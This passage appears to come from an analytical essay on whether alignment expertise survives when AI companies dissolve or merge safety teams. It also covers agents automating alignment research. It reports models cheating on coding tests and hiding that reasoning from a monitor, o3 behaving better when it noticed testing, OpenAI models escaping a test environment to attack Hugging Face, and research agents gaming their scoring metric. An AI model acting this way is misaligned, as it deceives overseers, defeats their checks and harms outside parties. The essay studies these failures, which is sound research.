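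These numbers suggest that plenty of researchers will consider alignment work if someone pays for it. That fits Aschenbrenner's belief that many more people could do it than have tried, but applying for a grant is easier than producing good research. The outsiders also had help from specialists in framing their problems. UK AISI's staff worked with shortlisted applicants to improve their plans and their explanations of how the research would make AI safer, before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals.

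The first projects started too recently to show whether newcomers do as well as experienced alignment researchers. There may not soon be another group to compare them with. The government promised a second round when it announced the awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

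### Where MATS alumni went

The 2024 MATS alumni survey is the best available record of how many people stay in alignment after entering it. Seventy-two people responded, or 46% of those who had attended the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were researching it independently, a total of 78%. Only one person, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities.

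The 54% of alumni who didn't reply could change this result a lot. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were doing alignment work. If those who didn't reply were half as likely to be doing it as those who did, the share for all alumni would be about 57%. If none of them were, it would be 36%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among respondents.

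The capabilities figure is also hard to interpret. A later correction to the survey lists three alumni who chose that category, two of whom answered too late to be included in the statistics. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the initial training of its models on large amounts of text. Another described their work at Anthropic as both alignment and pretraining, and the third was at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Including the late answers would raise the share from 1.4% to about 4%, but only one of the three had clearly moved to capabilities.

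Before its summer 2026 programme, MATS had trained 446 fellows and reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. These figures cover more than alignment research, since MATS also trains people in governance and security. Applications had risen about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer compared the odds of admission to Harvard's. Fellows who chose to compete for a place were presumably more committed to alignment than engineers whom a company assigned to it would be.

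MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, but the results don't establish where alumni work. MATS warns that the 123 people who chose to respond were mostly the engaged and successful ones. Some of the figures are also hard to believe. In one group of 18 recent alumni, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. The survey is more useful for learning what alumni thought they had gained. The most common answer was increased skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30). Alumni also mentioned professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). This fits what employers told MATS about the value of endorsements.

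### From safety research to building models

Some of the best-known moves out of safety research are difficult to classify. Dario Amodei helped start OpenAI's safety group and now runs Anthropic, which builds some of the world's most capable models and also employs a large alignment team. Sutskever and Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until both resigned in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence, while Leike joined Anthropic, where he still works on alignment. Amodei and Sutskever now decide what their companies work on, and those decisions could make them more or less useful to alignment than they were as researchers.

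The MATS alumni in pretraining are a better guide to what might happen if alignment researchers were dispersed to other teams, because they are ordinary researchers on teams that other people lead. They learn how companies build frontier models, which would help if they returned to alignment, and at Anthropic they still have alignment researchers as colleagues. They would be more isolated at a company that had closed its alignment team.

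None of the people described here left alignment for several years and then came back to it. Schulman went straight from alignment work at OpenAI to alignment work at Anthropic, and Aaronson never really stopped. The closest case is Aaronson's return to AI, which he had studied for a year or two as a graduate student before switching to quantum computing. More than 20 years later, he still knew the basic ideas behind neural networks but had to learn the recent work from people who were doing it. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he says he felt sheepish about lecturing on AI safety after only five months.

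## What happened when companies dissolved or merged safety teams

Closing a team moves many researchers at once, so it resembles dispersal more closely than any one person's career does. OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams since 2024. What happened to the researchers often differed from what happened to their projects or their authority over releases. For example, a company can keep all its safety researchers but remove their power to delay a launch.

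### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. Most of the company's previous alignment team joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and expected many other teams to contribute. Superalignment did research and did not decide which models the company released.

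Its best-known study was about how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. The team imitated this situation by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and then calculated

performance gap recovered = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's score, *C* is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *S* is its score after training on the weak model's answers. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *S* is 72%, the strong model has recovered 60% of the gap. In December 2023 the team reported that GPT-4, when supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, could perform roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Any good machine learning engineer could have run the training, but the decision to use a weak model in place of human supervisors was problem framing.

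OpenAI's long-term safety team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said this change had begun "weeks ago", so it may have started before either leader announced his departure.

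Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% of compute it had promised, and one said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. So the team was doing less than its members were capable of even before it closed, for reasons unrelated to their skill.

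The study of weak supervisors had twelve authors, and at least seven had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. OpenAI had dismissed two of the seven before the team closed. At least three of the seven, including Leike, went to Anthropic. At least three other authors stayed at OpenAI and kept publishing alignment research.

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated to Fortune that the number of people at the company working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had dropped from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk, but it didn't address his estimate.

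Some of the people who left OpenAI's safety teams continued safety work elsewhere. The 14 people who left in Kokotajlo's count were 47% of OpenAI's original 30. If 10 of them joined safety teams elsewhere, only 13% of the original 30 left the field. The real split is unknown, though the moves to Anthropic suggest that the share who left the field was well below the share who left OpenAI.

Many former members of Superalignment kept doing alignment work, as the survival view predicts. But they did it among colleagues with the same interests, on other safety teams at OpenAI or at Anthropic, which was hiring. The closure is therefore better evidence about whether alignment researchers can get through a reorganisation than about whether their skills would last on capabilities teams.

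### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI published two alignment papers in June 2024, a month after the closure. In one, researchers split GPT-4's internal state into 16 million features, and in the other, they trained a model to help people find bugs in code. Leike co-wrote both, so they were products of the old team. Papers often appear months after the work is done, so the first few after a closure are poor evidence of what a company can still do.

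Later work is more informative. In March 2025 Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. A weaker model could catch much of this by reading the stronger one's written reasoning. The researchers then penalised the stronger model for reasoning that looked suspicious. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. An engineer who didn't know to expect this could have seen the suspicious reasoning disappear and concluded that the training had worked.

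Baker, Gao and Manas Joglekar had all worked on the study of weak supervisors. Joglekar later led a study that trained models to confess when they had broken their instructions. At least these researchers could still frame safety questions after the team was gone.

OpenAI also developed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported using a version of it against scheming. o3's rate of covert misbehaviour, such as secretly withholding information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests. But the model also became more likely to notice that it was being tested, which explained part of the improvement.

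The latest example is the July 2026 study of reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues, published more than two years after Superalignment closed. Jenny Nitishinskaya, who led OpenAI's side of the study, had been one of Leike's co-authors on the bug-finding paper. The research direction came from Alexander Meinke of Apollo. So the study is good evidence that OpenAI still had people who could carry out difficult alignment research, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was producing the ideas. The March 2025 study is better evidence of the latter, since it was OpenAI's own.

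OpenAI's later work is mostly about faults in existing models, whereas Superalignment's official subject was models that don't exist yet. This change may reflect the drift towards tractable problems that Wentworth describes. It may also have happened because reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, gave researchers at every company new misbehaviour to study, whether or not the company had closed a team.

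Publications leave out a good deal of safety work, because a company may use its best work internally or decide not to release it. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more capable AI, left in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish. Fortune reported that the company's new chief economist took over some of his group's work and that OpenAI was reassigning other staff. If those people continued similar research under tighter publishing limits, a count of papers would overstate the loss. It would understate the loss if a company mainly published research that helped its reputation.

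### Teams with other purposes

A team's name can mislead readers about what a company lost by closing it. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's stated mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, so closing it probably ended little or no alignment research. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and announced in July that he was leaving after nine years of safety research there.

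Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team had worked on problems such as whether the company trained its models on varied enough data. Meta moved most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

Meta's case is the closest of these to real dispersal, because the staff joined teams whose main job was something else. But Meta's statement described its intentions, not how much time the members later spent on their old subject. Most of that subject also wasn't alignment in the sense used here. Colleagues and customers will often notice the same bias against certain users that a specialist checks for, but they will complain less about a model that behaves well only when it expects a test.

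### One leader for research and safety

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, already a vice-president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation. In a memo that Zeff quotes in Wired, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because the company now trained models more often and released them faster. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

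Having safety researchers work within training teams has strong advantages. A separate team that receives a finished model a few weeks before launch can find faults in it, but can do little about how the company trained it. A safety researcher who works with the training team could correct a grader before the model learns to exploit it. Shah's account of Google DeepMind also supports keeping safety researchers close to the people who build the product.

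The drawback is that Glaese has to weigh safety objections against research goals she is also responsible for, which is a concern if Ngo's comparison with cybersecurity holds. But OpenAI kept its safety teams, and Glaese was already head of alignment when she took the job, so the merger was much less drastic than sending each safety researcher to a different capabilities team. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

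OpenAI filled the vacancies from its own staff. Heidecke had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over safety systems in 2024 when Lilian Weng left. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, replaced him on an interim basis, and by August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety. On the loss view, a company will have to rebuild by hiring from outside, but so far OpenAI has not had to for these posts. Both successors already worked on safety, so their promotions show that OpenAI still had experienced safety staff, but not that engineers from other teams could have done the job.

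#### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that nobody disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for separate subjects. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but in Constantin's view no single team now has an overview of all the risks.

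A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Preventing such an escape takes knowledge of how well a model can hack, why it might try to leave a test, and how to contain it. If different people are responsible for those subjects, each could judge their own part acceptable and miss the danger of the combination. But the escape happened before the reported breakup, so having one team for catastrophic risks did not prevent it.

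Preparedness had already lost a leader to other work. In April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela announced that he had become an intern on a healthcare team, eleven years after he last contributed code. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity. Candela kept his knowledge of catastrophic risks when he moved, and OpenAI could presumably have drawn on it at any time during the following months. His move can't show whether that knowledge would still have been useful after several years.

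#### Who can stop a release

Research teams and release decisions were already partly separate at OpenAI. In 2025 the company put all its safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, according to Obsolete. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal left in July 2026 and cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy.

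| Team and company | People | Projects | Authority over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI (2024) | Some stayed on other teams; many left, several for Anthropic | Alignment research continued, mostly on existing models | Never decided releases |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI (2026) | All seven moved to other teams; the leader later left | Promotion of the company's mission lost its own team | Not part of its stated job |
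| Responsible AI, Meta (2023) | Most joined the product group, others infrastructure | Meta said members would keep supporting this work | Unclear |
| Preparedness, OpenAI (2026, closure disputed) | No known job losses | Continued, divided by subject | Advisory group recommends; company leaders decide |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the same week as the July merger and reported that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Its staff could evidently still find such behaviour, and its leaders may have had good reasons to think the remaining risk was acceptable. But neither machine learning skill nor alignment expertise gives staff the authority to hold back a model when they find a fault, so authority should be recorded separately from both.

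### People who left over how companies behave

Many safety researchers have quit over disagreements with their companies, so it is hard to say how many left because of a reorganisation. Leike's public complaints were about priorities and computing power. He might well have resigned even if OpenAI had meant to keep his team.

A Lawfare article argued that the 2024 resignations from OpenAI were themselves a warning, because people who took the risk from AI seriously would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. According to the article, OpenAI had the best AI systems to study, excellent colleagues and immense resources, so an engineer who wanted to solve alignment could hardly find a better job. The argument is weaker for Leike, who gave up less because he could continue the same work at Anthropic, than for people who left without a comparable job to go to.

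Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently working on pretraining. He resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought that people who understood the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

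Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about much of the risk and disagree mainly about whether to keep working at a frontier company, which isn't a difference in expertise.

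Coxon was working on pretraining, not on a safety team. If Anthropic had suddenly needed more alignment researchers, someone with his skills and concerns would have been an obvious person to reassign. A company that counts such people as a reserve of alignment researchers has to allow for the possibility that those most worried about AI will leave first.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a month later. He criticized the company's culture and wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's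 *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson also mentioned that three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. This is partly because the company has grown so fast, but it suggests a limit on how long any company can keep alignment expertise in its other teams. If a quarter of former alignment researchers leave each year, only about 42% remain after three years, even if those who stay forget nothing. Some of those who left would presumably be at other AI companies, where they might be doing alignment work, but their old employer could no longer reassign them.

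In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, urged people who put safety first to leave frontier AI companies. If many of them did, those companies would lose both current safety work and people they might later need for it. The field could keep most of their expertise if they joined outside research groups, the way many members of Superalignment joined Anthropic.

But outside groups can't do some of the same work without the companies' help. The study of reward-seeking, for example, needed o3 checkpoints that only OpenAI had and someone there who understood the question well enough to train the models.

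## What AI agents show about the parts of the job

Machine learning skill is hard to separate from knowledge of alignment in people, because most alignment researchers have some of both. The two are easier to separate in AI agents, which are language models that write code, run experiments and act on the results, sometimes for days. By 2026 agents had strong general machine learning skill, and researchers could give one copy of an agent a fully framed problem, give another copy less framing, and compare the results.

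An agent is still an imperfect stand-in for an engineer from another field. Its training data probably included much of the published alignment literature, whereas most academics in Field's survey hardly knew three of the four safety terms. It may also lack judgment that any experienced scientist has. An agent's success on a framed problem is therefore good evidence of what machine learning skill can supply. If it does badly without the framing, the missing ability may not be specific to alignment.

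### A problem that came with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the Superalignment team's problem of training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The score was again the share of the performance gap recovered. Wen and colleagues chose the problem, the metric, the two models and the datasets.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and scored 0.23 on a dataset of preferences between chatbot replies. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human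 score. More than half of the improvement therefore needed no human direction beyond the problem and its metric.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The two researchers tuned other people's methods, while the agents could invent their own and check their scores on the test data without limit.

The agents also gamed the metric. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Agents also worked out some of the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The team disqualified these entries, but no one on it had predicted them.

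Running the programs is useless here because the weak model stands for people supervising an AI system whose work they can't check. It would look like a sensible solution to an engineer who knew only the metric, because seeing that this high score is worthless requires knowing what the score is for.

Some of the results transferred. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting the model's own judgments was too simple. Anthropic called the problem "unusually well-suited to automation", since most alignment problems have no single objective score.

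### Agents against 28 safety researchers

A follow-up covered ten known faults, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce each one. People again chose the benchmarks, three to five for each fault. For each benchmark the team calculated

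share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

and combined the shares by taking their geometric mean. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others. When the team let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the results didn't generalise, so the agents' engineering was only as useful as the choice of benchmarks allowed.

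The human competitors were 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had all published on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results. People submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours of work on average. It was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was luck.

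Two sets of 30 agent runs give a more relevant comparison for problem framing. In one set each agent started from a researcher's idea, and in the other the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which counts against the loss view if choosing a direction means choosing a method for a known fault. But people had already decided which faults mattered and how to measure them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A company that had closed its alignment team would face this problem if a model failed in a way the company's tests had missed.

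The methods transferred better than in the first study, working on models up to 4.7 times larger and in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Agents may soon be able to do much of an alignment team's routine work on known faults.

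### Questions without a score

Researchers at Princeton, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested what happens when agents get a question but no metric. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question, from the institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was an ordinary machine learning question about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was built for. The original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

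The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first hypotheses were much like the authors' own, but they abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the experimental design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Both agents finished with more than half their money unspent.

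Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. However, repeating one experiment with an OpenAI model produced nearly all the same failures. The agents also failed on the ordinary machine learning question, where they got the lower score. They lacked a general sense of when evidence is good enough and when to start again, which a strong capabilities researcher would have.

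Wen and colleagues expect that the main bottleneck in alignment research will become designing evaluations that agents can optimise for without gaming. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, reports that agents also need help with this. In the study, agents built benchmarks for testing AI research agents, with different amounts of human direction. A good benchmark should be hard for a strong model, so a lower score from that model indicates a better benchmark, as long as the tasks are valid.

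| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors have answered a reviewer's criticism | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Same | Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Same | Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 84.4 |

Naming a worthwhile subject helped less than explaining how to measure it, at least for the first subject. The evidence is thin, since each benchmark had only ten tasks and the result obtained without direction comes from a single run. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

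### What can be checked

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers an explanation for this mixture of success and failure in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can check empirical alignment research by experiment, as in other sciences, and some of it has a single number to improve. They can't check conceptual research by experiment or formal proof, so they can only think and argue about it. Developing threat models, planning for systems that don't exist yet and judging whether the overall case for a model's safety holds up are largely conceptual. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate, since people have a much better record of agreeing about what they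 can test.

Results in mathematics support this. In 2026 AI systems proved major open conjectures, which takes much more than fast engineering. A proof can be original and still be checked line by line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can greatly outperform ordinary ones, on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result.

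But people had supplied the exact statement to be proved. One of them, Scott Aaronson, spent two years at OpenAI looking for equally precise alignment questions and found few. If agents can quickly settle a question once someone has stated it formally, the ability to state it that way becomes more valuable.

The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues fit Carlsmith's distinction less well, because the agents failed even though both questions were empirical. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay had already objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual progress, and gave the example that published figures for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals differ widely. Even when an experiment is easy to run, its results can be hard to interpret. Agents seem to do best when each attempt is easy to score, which isn't true of every question that experiments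 can test.

Agents are also improving at conceptual reasoning, on the available measures. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tested how well models rate philosophical and AI risk arguments, answer consistently and reason about decision theory. By August the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

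However, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Opus 5 did no better than chance at predicting which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while another researcher would have agreed about 77% of the time. So a model can be excellent at engineering and good at judging arguments but still lack alignment researchers' taste in research.

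It is less clear that this taste is worth having. Baig and colleagues found that before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% comes from pairs where a researcher felt confident after discussion and saw a large difference in quality. The study had only ten researchers, who initially had about six minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If experienced researchers agree so little, dispersing them would destroy less shared expertise than the loss view assumes. A few of them might still be much better judges than the rest, but measuring agreement can't identify them.

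### If agents supply the engineering

In these experiments, agents did nearly all the engineering, and people chose the question, the metric or both. If alignment teams come to work this way, agents would take over the many posts that employers can fill with capable engineers from other fields. Those hires are the survival view's best evidence, which would then matter less. The loss view would concern most of the work left for people, and employers told MATS they expect something similar.

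Suppose a project takes 100 hours of engineering and 10 hours of framing and checking. If agents did the engineering, one person could run eleven projects in the time that one used to take, and ten people could do the work of 110. But if checking the agents' results took another 30 hours per project, the ten could do the work of only about 27. In both cases, a company that kept the right ten people would lose much less than one that dispersed everybody, and adding engineers couldn't make up for losing those ten.

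Checking could well take that long. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute (2026) expect agents to make mistakes that human reviewers are bad at spotting. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested for scheming. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it. Separate results can also share a hidden assumption, in which case ten reassuring studies may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues think a shared assumption is more likely when copies of the same model did all ten studies.

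Anthropic suggests that agents may need less human taste than this implies, because they can quickly try so many ideas that some will succeed. This is plausible for half-hour training runs like those in Chen and colleagues' study. But some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and testing each idea would then take that long.

People outside alignment teams may also have the scarce judgment. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divided the work of building advanced models into engineering and research, which it described as deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. Capabilities researchers do this kind of research every day, so a company could put its best ones in charge of alignment agents, and they would probably avoid most of the mistakes that Kirgis and colleagues saw. They would still need to know what each metric stands for.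 In the weak-to-strong study, a paragraph could have explained that to them, but only after someone had thought of using a weak model in place of human supervisors.

### If agents learn framing from the written record

The dispersal of alignment experts would do much less harm if agents could learn problem framing from what alignment researchers have already written. A company that had lost its experts could then ask an agent which threat models apply to a new failure and how to test them. One reason to expect progress, according to Carlsmith, is that automated empirical researchers could run many experiments on how to get good conceptual work out of AI systems and how to evaluate it.

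Some evidence suggests that agents learn from earlier research. In one run, Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey that their agents normally read, and the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on 700,000 pairs of papers to judge which paper in a pair would be cited more, a task at which it did better than GPT-5.2. But a model trained this way might learn which alignment papers are popular without learning which ones matter.

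Agents may also learn to repeat published work. When Chen and colleagues' agents proposed methods for addressing the tendency to agree with users, 98% were versions of one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) tested something closer to framing. Models saw the main finding of an alignment paper and had up to 64 guesses at its other experiments. Together, they guessed all eight experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another, and newer models weren't clearly better. The test covered only four papers, too few to draw much from, and counted a reasonable experiment as a miss if it wasn't in the paper. Still, the results suggest that agents can reconstruct the expected checks more easily than an unusual line of thought.

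Agents could improve the record themselves. Researchers usually publish only what worked, whereas the agents in the weak-to-strong study logged every unsuccessful idea. A newcomer could search those logs after the team had gone, but wouldn't learn why the team had chosen the problem unless somebody had written that down too. If most alignment researchers stopped adding to the record, it would also become dated, and agents would learn threat models from people who had studied older systems.
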